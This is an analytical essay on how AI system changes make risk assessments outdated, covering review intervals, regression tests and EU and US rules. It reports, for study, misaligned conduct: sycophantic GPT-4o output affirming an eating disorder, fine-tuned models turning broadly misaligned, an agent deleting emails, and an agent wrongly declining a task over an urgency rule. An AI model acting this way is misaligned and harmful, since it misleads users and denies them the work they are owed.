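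These experiments used training data designed to produce a problem, and most companies don't fine-tune models on thousands of sabotaged programs. But they show that looking at the data is a poor way to predict the result. In another experiment from the same research group, the training data included 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite composer. The interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi says that the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, that the model began to identify as him, and that the data would have passed a thorough safety audit.

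A milder side effect reached the public by accident. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other creatures more and more often. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to creature metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. The other third came from elsewhere. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but later training spread the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that no drop in a test score pointed to the cause, as one might with an ordinary bug. The company investigated because the mentions kept increasing and employees kept reporting them.

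### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how a change can pass a company's tests and still go wrong.

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the previous May. For each update, engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the combined model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and reward signals score them, which makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

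The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. It says only that each change may have contributed. Even with full access to the model and its training, the company could not immediately say how much each one mattered.

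Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety checks concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the training had just started to reward those ratings, so a good result was weaker evidence than it appeared.

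Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its written principles for the model discouraged it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions.

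The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, and ChatGPT supplied them.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even based on testers' impressions. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

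OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, so testing the changes separately was not the main mistake, though it would have made the cause harder to find. Three changes can produce seven combinations, counting each change alone, and ten can produce 1,023. No company is likely to train and test a model for every combination. Testing more combinations also wouldn't reveal sycophancy if none of the tests measures it.

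### Regression testing

The standard remedy in software engineering is regression testing. A team keeps a fixed set of cases with known acceptable results and reruns them all after each change. If a case that used to pass now fails, the team investigates before releasing the new version. The company with the office agent, for example, could keep 200 tasks that check whether the agent asks before emailing outsiders, and run them whenever the provider announces a new model.

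*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adapts this method for companies that rely on someone else's model. The company first sets measurable requirements for the model. It then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure could cause and scores each group separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another. If a new version falls below the required score in any group, a person reviews it before the company adopts it. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required data format every time and produce no security violations.

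They tried this by hand on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. The prompts covered authentication, data checking and structured output. The authentication and database code stayed fairly stable from one model to another, while structured output changed more. One model added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, and another wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. These differences might not have shown up in a single average score.

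They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that Anthropic had made an undisclosed change. But repeated runs of the same prompts sometimes passed and sometimes failed, and the web interface they used did not show exact model versions, so the difference may also have been due to chance.

A few repeats are not enough to detect a moderate decline. An agent that used to pass a test almost every time and now fails it one time in ten would still pass five runs in a row 59% of the time. The team would need about 30 runs to bring that chance below 5%, by the earlier formula for clean tests (p ≈ 3/n). For 200 tasks, that means about 6,000 runs after every change.

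Repeating tests more times can't help with a behaviour that none of them covers. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote their prompts by anticipating failures, and that nobody has a principled way to measure how much of a model's relevant behaviour such a set covers. Plain-language requests lack the clear limits that help testers of ordinary software choose inputs. If a function accepts ages from 18 to 65, for example, testers can try 17, 18, 65 and 66, because errors tend to occur at the limits.

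A larger set of tests can still miss a decline, as happened with the instruction in Claude Code to write less. Anthropic says the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, lowered code quality. According to InfoQ (2026), the original tests were too narrow to detect the drop, and many employees were using different builds from customers. Anthropic has since promised to test every system prompt change more broadly on each model and to release changes gradually.

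Teams can supplement a fixed set of tests with others that don't depend on guessing what might go wrong. They can give the old and new versions the same sample of real tasks and have people compare the answers for any differences. They can also test behaviour far from the purpose of the change, as in the fine-tuning experiments where researchers asked a coding model for personal advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, and compares the results with those from harmless training. This helps separate the effects of the change from faults the model already had. Any of these methods can reveal unexpected behaviour, but they take people's time, and OpenAI's experience shows that a company may disregard what those people notice.

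### Outdated rules in a coding agent's files

Changes can also make the instructions and documents around a model inaccurate. Many coding agents start each session by reading rule files that tell them how a project works and what to avoid. If someone renames a program, every file that mentions the old name becomes outdated, and an agent may act on the old information.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied this in a personal collection of documents and small programs that three AI tools edited daily. Over six weeks, 118 failures by the tools or the system around them were recorded. The largest group was 48 outdated statements, although audits on a single day found 35 of those. Since one person designed, used and studied the system, these proportions may not apply elsewhere.

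An AI model audited the documents every month. To test how much such an audit finds, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three Claude models each audit a copy of the collection three times. The copy contained 47 statements already known to be outdated. The best model, Sonnet 5.5, found about half of them in an average run and 30 across its three runs combined. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of the findings in each run were correct, so a short list of accurate findings could easily give the impression that little else was wrong. The test may have been too easy, because an earlier AI audit had originally found 22 of the 47 statements.

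The audits did best when two current files contradicted each other. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 outdated statements of that kind, but only two of the five that a reader could recognise as outdated only from the edit history. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also planted 20 errors. The models found most of the wrong schedules and renamed items, but caught incorrect descriptions of what a program does only a third of the time. To notice these, an auditor has to understand the program as well as compare names and numbers.

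Simple automatic checks worked better for facts that a program can verify. In one test, an agent added a new set of instructions and had to update the totals in other files. Without a check, it left a total wrong in all three runs. With a check that blocked the change until the numbers matched, it corrected the totals in both runs it completed. But each check covered only one kind of error, and a different kind turned up within one to nine days of each new check.

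Some fixes caused new problems. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a timer that synchronised files between computers, so that agents would stop editing old copies. The timer sometimes ran the synchronisation while an agent was working, which created conflicts between versions of a file. Other fixes may have become unnecessary. When Sonnet 5.5 repeated four tasks that had once gone wrong, three of the old failures did not recur even without the fix, though three runs of each are too few to rule them out. On a fifth task, the agent read the current date from the computer's clock and concluded that deadlines in the old files were close. An unrelated rule about focusing on urgent work then led it to decline the task in all six runs.

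## How often to reassess

The simplest remedy for an outdated assessment is to repeat it more often. How much this helps depends on how many changes happen between reviews, how long each review takes, and how quickly an unnoticed change can do harm.

### Time spent relying on an outdated assessment

We assume that changes relevant to risk arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, and that a company reviews its system every T years. Each assessment is up to date until the first change, then outdated until the next review. For now, we also assume that a review takes no time and misses nothing.

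The chance that a given day passes without a change is about 1 − r/365. The chance that t years pass without one is that figure multiplied by itself 365t times, which is very close to e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over the whole interval, from t = 0 to t = T, gives the share of the time that the assessment is up to date:

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

The rest of the time, the company is relying on an outdated assessment:

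outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

When rT is small, this is roughly rT/2, because the chance of a change between two reviews is about rT. A change falls on average halfway through the interval, so the assessment is outdated for the remaining half.

| Changes per year | Yearly review | Quarterly review | Monthly review | Weekly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.2 | 60% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
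| 52 | 98% | 92% | 77% | 37% |

The first two rates are close to Chauvin and colleagues' estimates for the average endpoint and for the provider with the most frequent changes. The third might apply to an agent whose tools, prompts and notes change every week.

Search engines have a similar problem, because they keep copies of web pages that change without notice. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, derived the same formula for those copies. They calculated that keeping a copy up to date 80% of the time takes about two visits for every change. To test the assumption that pages change at random, they visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the prediction. The 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found at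 189 endpoints are probably too few for a similar check on AI models.

A system with several independent sources of change changes more often than it would from any one source alone. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) uses the standard result that the rates of independent random processes add up. Suppose the office agent's provider makes one risk-relevant change a year, employees make two by connecting new tools, and the agent makes four by saving notes and programs. At seven changes a year, an assessment reviewed quarterly is outdated 53% of the time. An assessor who considered only the provider's changes would have expected 12%.

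Cho and Garcia-Molina also worked out how to divide a limited number of checks, and the result surprised them. In one example, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the search engine can make five visits a day in total. To keep as many copies as possible up to date, it should never visit the page that changes most often, because a fresh copy of that page is soon outdated. If the aim is instead to limit how long copies have been outdated, it should visit all five about equally often.

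A company that followed the first rule would neglect the AI system that changes fastest, which could also be the most dangerous. The rule is a poor guide to managing risk because it treats all systems as equally important. But it shows that extra reviews help least with the systems that change most often, which may need a different kind of control.

### Adding the time the assessment takes

If a report takes D years to complete after the assessor has examined the system, it is already D years old when the company starts to rely on it, and T + D years old when the next report replaces it. Averaging over those ages gives:

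outdated share = 1 − e^(−rD) × (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

With quarterly reviews, a delay of a tenth of a year (about five weeks) raises the outdated share from 12% to 20% at one change a year, and from 23% to 38% at 2.2 changes a year.

The delay also limits what more frequent reviews can achieve. Even if the company began a new assessment every day, each report would describe the system as it was five weeks earlier. The outdated share could not fall below about 10% if the system changed once a year, or below 99% if it changed weekly. With weekly changes, cutting the delay to one week would lower the limit only to 63%. For a system that changes quickly, finishing each assessment sooner can therefore be more useful than starting assessments more often.

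### The comparison with proof tests

Engineers use a similar calculation for emergency equipment. A storage tank may have a safety system that prevents overflow if the normal controls fail. If the safety system breaks, nobody may notice until a test reveals the fault or the tank overflows. Engineers therefore run proof tests at regular intervals to look for hidden failures.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems of this kind, requires estimating the average probability that the protection will fail when needed. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that, for equipment used less than once a year, this probability equals the average share of time the protection is out of action. If hidden failures occur randomly at rate λ and tests are τ apart, that share is roughly λτ/2, which has the same form as rT/2.

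Repair time has much the same effect as a delay in finishing an assessment. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that, in the standard's simplified formulas, a hidden failure lasts on average for half the test interval plus the repair time. One of their examples is a valve in an undersea well. If a crew tests it every six months and a repair takes one month because the company has to hire a rig, the average failure lasts four months.

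Lundteigen and Rausand give an example of a component with two hidden failures per million hours of use. With yearly tests, about 56 tests pass before the first failure, and the component is out of action about 0.9% of the time. The numbers for AI systems are far less favourable, since a model that changes once a year has a rate of change more than 50 times the component's failure rate.

The usual calculation for proof tests assumes that the crew repairs whatever it finds and leaves the equipment as good as new, whereas a review only updates the description of the system. If the risk has become unacceptable, someone still has to reduce it. A broken safety valve does damage only if the tank starts to overflow while the valve is broken, but an agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day can start doing harm within minutes of a change.

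Both kinds of check can miss things, and checking more often does not help with what they miss. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, calculated failure probabilities for several imaginary safety systems. In one case, a crew tests a component every six months, and each test can detect 90% of the types of failure that would otherwise stay hidden. The other 10% stay hidden for all eight years of the calculation. At the failure rates Brissaud and Oliveira used, the detectable failures put the component out of action about 0.27% of the time and the undetectable ones about 0.47%. Monthly tests would cut the first figure to less than 0.05% but leave the second unchanged.

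The same is true of AI tests. Running OpenAI's pre-launch tests every week would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### What the calculation leaves out

Most changes probably do not affect risk, and if r includes them, the formula overstates how much of the time the assessment is outdated. If only one in ten of 2.2 yearly changes matters, r should be 0.22, and yearly review leaves the assessment outdated 10% of the time instead of 60%. But a company often can't tell in advance which changes matter.

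Changes also tend to cluster. A provider might release a new model, then adjust its filters, system prompt and routing within the same week. Four separate changes a year would leave a yearly assessment outdated 75% of the time. If all four came in one burst, and the bursts came at random, it would be outdated only about 37% of the time. If the provider releases a model every February, timing matters more than frequency. A yearly review in January is outdated for about eleven months, and one in March for about one. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication* (Li, Cline and Loguinov, 2016) extends the mathematics to changes that do not arrive at random in this way.

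Some faults end before anyone reviews the system. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. A monthly review has roughly a one in six chance of falling within a given five-day period, and otherwise it would miss the fault. The formula is too pessimistic about such faults in one respect, because the old assessment becomes accurate again once the provider reverses the change, though by then the harm has happened.

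The formula also treats an assessment as either current or outdated, however much has changed. For a system that changes weekly, switching from yearly to monthly review lowers the outdated share only from 98% to 77%, but it cuts the average number of unassessed changes from 26 to about two. *Online Learning for Active Cache Synchronization* (2020) accounts for this with a penalty for outdated copies that grows as changes accumulate. If several small changes have to combine before they cause harm, monthly review could help far more than the drop in the outdated share suggests.

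Frequent reassessment would not have helped Summer Yue, whose agent started deleting emails as soon as it lost an instruction. When a single change can cause serious harm within minutes, even an assessment that is outdated only 1% of the time may offer too little protection.

### Safety margins for growing capability

Some changes are gradual enough to plan for. A developer might test its best model, conclude that it is not capable enough to help with a dangerous task, and rely on that conclusion for the next six months while releasing better models. The developer can allow for these improvements by requiring the tested model to score well below the level it considers dangerous.

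Suppose a model's score rises by g points a year, assessments are T years apart, and each takes D years to complete. The conclusion has to hold for T + D years, from the day of the test until the next report is ready. The model should therefore pass only if its score is more than g(T + D) points below the danger threshold.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. With assessments every six months and a delay of a tenth of a year, the margin below the danger threshold is 14 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 8.4 points. If the threshold were 175, a model scoring above 166.6 would fail.

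This works only if progress stays close to the trend. Before September 2024, the record had been rising by about 6 points a year, and the same calculation would have given a margin of 3.6 points. A new training method then produced a gain of almost twice that margin in 12 weeks, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June 2024 to o1-mini's 136.6.

Even if the trend continues, the next record could be well above it. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to 12 November 2026, gives 168.0, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. A developer that wanted to allow for a score at the top of that range would need about 6 more points of margin, or about 14.4 in total, slightly more than a year of normal growth.

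The scale also shifts. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the same model 166, presumably because Epoch AI had revised its estimates. The two-point difference is about a quarter of the 8.4-point margin.

A general index is a poor measure of risk. It hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering, which may matter more to someone worried about automated hacking. A high score also does not guarantee practical ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the two highest-scoring models on the index did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from its work. The index also does not measure a model's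 safeguards, its permissions or who is using it, all of which affect how much harm it can do.

A developer would do better to measure growth in the specific ability that worries it. Epoch AI, for example, keeps a separate index for cybersecurity, and its *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model on that index is six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap persists, a company should not rely for much more than six months on the assumption that attackers can't download a model as good as today's best.

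### When a shorter interval is enough

Reviewing more often works well when changes that matter are rare, reviews are quick and harm builds up slowly. If one such change happens a year, a company can keep its assessment up to date 95% of the time with about ten quick reviews a year. If they happen weekly, it would need about 500, which is realistic only for automated tests.

The best interval also depends on what reviews cost. *An Optimal Trade-off between Content Freshness and Refresh Cost* (2010) studies this choice for web content, on the assumption that each further change adds to the cost of an outdated copy. In a simple version for risk assessment, each review costs C, and each change that nobody has assessed adds an expected loss of h per year until the next review. The total yearly cost is

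C/T + hrT/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2C/(hr))

If a review costs £5,000 and h is £40,000, a system that changes once a year needs a review every six months, at a total cost of £20,000 a year, half for the reviews and half in expected losses. With four changes a year, the best interval is three months and the total is £40,000. With weekly changes, the best interval is about 25 days and the total is about £144,000. If a system that changes weekly is worth less than £144,000 a year to the company, no review interval makes it worth running. The company would have to make assessments cheaper, limit the harm each change can do, or allow fewer changes.

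## Reassessment triggered by changes, and changes approved in advance

A company can reassess a system whenever something about it changes, instead of waiting for a scheduled date. The company has to decide what to watch, who judges whether a change is material (important enough to require a new assessment or a disclosure), and how much of the old assessment to redo. For the office agent, the company might watch the model's name, the list of connected tools and the agent's saved notes, have a security officer judge each change, and rerun the tests on outside emails when the officer thinks it necessary.

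A trigger works only for changes that somebody notices. In the earlier example, the agent had seven risk-relevant changes a year, one of them made by the provider. Suppose the company misses that one but notices the other six and fully reviews the system immediately after each. The assessment is then outdated whenever the latest change was the provider's. If changes arrive at random, that is one seventh of the time, or about 14%. This share depends only on the proportion of changes the company misses, not on the total number.

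Adding the trigger to quarterly reviews would cut the outdated share from 53% to about 8%, because a missed change would go unassessed only until the next noticed change or quarterly review.

These figures assume that every triggered review covers the whole system. But a company that connects a calendar tool will probably test only that tool, and would not discover that the provider had altered the model in the meantime. If triggered reviews cover only the part that changed, the provider's changes go unnoticed until the next quarterly review, and the assessment is outdated 12% of the time. Without the quarterly review, it would stay outdated indefinitely after the first unannounced update.

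### The EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses both events and dates to trigger reassessment. Its safety and security chapter, by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues, is for providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that following the Code is optional, and that a provider can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

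Providers who sign up promise to run lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point could be a length of time, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computation per answer, or new "affordances", meaning things the model's surroundings allow it to do. Providers also promise to look more closely or carry out a full assessment if these tests or incident reports raise concerns.

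In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. It must do this before putting a model on the market, and again whenever it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The *Code of Practice*'s examples of such grounds include material changes in the model's abilities, through further training, extra tools or more computation per answer, and material changes in how customers use it. Some grounds can arise without any change to the model, such as a serious incident with a similar model or a better test that casts doubt on the old results.

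A provider that deliberately makes a material change to a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If something else triggers the reassessment, the provider has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it. The provider need not repeat the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. This saves work, but the provider can easily misjudge which parts those are, because changes to a model often have unexpected effects.

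The fixed dates are a backup. For its most capable models, a provider must send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules, an updated report at least every six months. It must also review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it. The six-monthly report is not required if the model has not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one the provider has already assessed.

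A provider must reassess between reports only after a material change, but the first exception lets it skip the six-monthly report only if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances "have not changed" at all. A series of changes that were each too small to be material should therefore still lead to an update within six months, unless another exception applies.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

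### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers to reassess high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, mainly after certain changes rather than on fixed dates. The provider must check the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Reassessment has a fixed deadline only if an outside body has certified the system, because the certificate expires after at most four or five years. Providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments, so they have no certificate to renew.

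Most of these duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the amended Act will take full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the deadline has moved to 2 December 2027 for most systems in one large group of high-risk uses, including hiring. A company that modifies a system it bought can also take on a provider's duties. For example, an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants could become responsible for assessing the adapted system.

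The European Commission has suggested that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model should count as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the system around the model.

A compute threshold also works poorly for some kinds of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples, which must have taken a tiny fraction of the original training compute. A company that did the same by accident would be far below the threshold. The amount of compute is easy to check, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a model's behaviour will change.

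### California and New York

Two American states regulate developers of frontier models, which they define as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

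The final text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the requirement mirrors California's.

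Neither state defines "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. The framework also largely determines what the developer must redo, because the RAISE Act requires a summary of the assessments conducted under the framework and lists no tests to repeat.

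Scheduled reviews and summaries fill some of the gaps between reports. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and every three months they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. In New York, a developer can agree on a different schedule with the regulator. The quarterly summaries matter because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a developer that modifies a model only for its own staff doesn't have to publish a report, however large the modification.

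| Rule | Fixed dates | Events |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Report every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; framework review every 12 months | Release of a model; grounds to believe that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Expiry of an outside body's certificate, if there is one | Substantial modification |
| California's SB 53 | Internal-use summary every three months; framework review every year | Release of a new or substantially modified model |
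| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, or another agreed schedule for the summaries | As in California |

A developer's own criteria have some legal force. New York can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the framework says that any new tool triggers a review, the developer could be fined for skipping it. But this also gives the developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague criteria, since it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to review "significant" changes.

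### Who decides what is material

Kwon and Casper criticise the EU's Code and the two state laws alike for letting the developer judge whether its own changes are material. In their example, a developer assesses an internal system in January and then alters it daily through February, with fine-tuning, new tools and new ways of working. If the developer's criteria treat each day's change as immaterial, nothing has triggered a disclosure by March, even if the system can do much more by then. The quarterly report, when it falls due, contains a summary, not the underlying test results, so the regulator has little evidence to check the developer's judgement against.

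This can go wrong even when the developer acts in good faith. OpenAI expected the sycophantic GPT-4o update to be subtle, so a rule that relied on the company's own view of which changes were material would probably not have required more scrutiny than the update received.

The regulator could instead list the changes that always require reassessment. The best argument against this is that the list would miss new kinds of change. Someone drafting it in 2023 would surely have included retraining, but might not have thought of how long a model reasons before it answers, which became important a year later. Very few people would have listed switching the model that writes an agent's summaries, yet in Chen's tests that switch alone made one agent break company rules far more often. A list can also require too much. If it included every change to the servers, providers would spend much of their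 time documenting updates such as new graphics drivers.

Kwon and Casper acknowledge much of this. They suggest a law could set a mechanical threshold, such as the total computation an internal system has used. A regulator could verify this, but the threshold might be "over- or under-inclusive". The law could instead depend on what a system does, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or it has access to sensitive infrastructure. This would track risk more closely, but regulators would again have to rely on what the developer told them.

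The argument against a fixed list is a convincing case for a flexible rule, but not for giving the developer the last word on how to apply it. A law could combine a short list of changes that always count with a general duty to reassess after others of similar importance. The *Code of Practice* already has the general duty and a list of examples, but it lacks an easy way for anyone but the developer to check decisions *not* to reassess. Kwon and Casper also suggest requiring developers to keep auditable records of every modification, which would help. An inspector who read the records in March could judge February's changes together, even if nobody had considered them material at the time.

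*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) has a related proposal for a public classification that would make providers' choices visible. It argues that the AI Office enforces the rules using definitions that providers partly set themselves, and that providers don't have to disclose that decisions such as when to stop testing are choices. Under the proposal, companies would still make their own choices, but outsiders could see if one company's were much more lenient than the others'.

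### Triggers in AI companies' own policies

AI companies were using triggers before any of these laws existed. Their early policies, since replaced, relied mainly on "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, set the trigger at a twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase under its first Frontier Safety Framework.

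These multiples imply different testing schedules. If a company's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a twofold trigger would require tests about every 3.6 months, a fourfold trigger every 7.2 months and a sixfold trigger every 9.3 months. If growth sped up, the tests would come sooner without anyone revising the policy, which is an advantage over fixed dates.

Compute was a natural trigger for reassessment at companies mainly worried about the next, larger model. They know how much they are using and can plan a test for a particular point in training. But giving a finished model a web browser or a long-term memory takes no training compute, so Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a time limit. Both planned to test again every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning, and Anthropic's rule also covered better tools. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its limit to six months' worth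 of accumulated improvements. It has since replaced that version of its policy.

The laws have made these policies look more alike. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, takes most of its content from the EU's Code and some from SB 53. Like the Code, it has separate triggers for lighter and full evaluations. Because it is a template, it shows what a compliant policy could contain but not how often a real company's triggers lead to a new assessment.

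### Approving a change before making it

A trigger can burden a company that expects to update a product regularly, since every update may lead to a new review. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved medical device must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve some changes in advance. If the original application included a *predetermined change control plan* and the FDA authorised it, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application.

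Under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first describes each change in enough detail for the FDA to review it. The second is a protocol for making and checking the changes. It covers the data the manufacturer will use, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will receive and be told about the update. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol deals with the risks, and considers how the changes could affect one another.

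For example, the maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might expect hospitals to buy a new type of scanner and plan to retrain the program on the new images. The plan might require a test on 1,000 scans from several hospitals, none of them used to develop the program. The new version might have to find at least 90% of strokes on the new scanner without doing worse on the old ones. If it passes, the maker releases it and records the results. If it finds only 88%, the plan does not authorise its release, and the maker can't simply lower the minimum, because the FDA approved that minimum along with the change.

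This moves the judgement about materiality earlier. The regulator decides which changes are acceptable before the manufacturer has spent money on them and before anyone knows whether a particular result will be convenient. Similarly, under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented it at the time of the first assessment, even if the system continues to learn while in use. Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, by contrast, a provider's report describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some warning, but the Office does not approve the changes in advance.

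A plan can't cover a change that nobody has thought of. It also has to keep the device within its intended use, so the maker of the stroke program could not use a plan to add tumour detection. These limits are less of a problem for a program that does one thing than for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. Tests of whether a change achieved its purpose would also have missed most of the side effects described earlier, including sycophancy and goblins.

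The method also works only if whoever holds the plan controls the changes. The company with the office agent could write a plan for moving to a new model in which it first runs the 200 email tests 30 times each, then tests a copy of the agent with its current memory, and switches only if both go well. This would work for a new version that the provider announced, but not for a silent update, because the company would already be using the new version before it could run the tests.

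### Many small losses

Most acceptance tests allow a new version to be slightly worse than the old one. Test results vary by chance, and a company may accept a small loss in one area for a gain in another. The trouble comes when it repeats the comparison. Suppose the office agent handles 95% of test cases correctly, and the company accepts any update that scores no more than 2 points below the version in use. Five updates that each lose 2 points would all pass:

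95 → 93 → 91 → 89 → 87 → 85

The agent now makes three times as many mistakes as it did at the start (15 in 100 instead of 5), though no single update broke the rule. After k updates, the rule only limits the total loss to 2k points.

In some drug trials, researchers need to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last and then becomes the standard for the next trial, a drug that hardly works could eventually win approval. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon applied the idea to AI in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). They treated each proposed update as a statistical test and simulated long series of updates under different approval rules. Simple rules that set no limit on errors across the whole series regularly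 led to bio-creep.

Part of the problem is that repeated testing makes a bad approval more likely. A test may have only a 5% probability of approving an unacceptably bad update, but if a company tries 20 such updates, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed rules that limit bad approvals over the whole series, partly by making the test stricter or looser depending on the results so far. In their simulations, these rules kept bad approvals under control and still let most of the useful updates through. They worked out the guarantees for the simple case where the patients and the source of the data stay the same, and similar conditions are unlikely to hold for an office agent.

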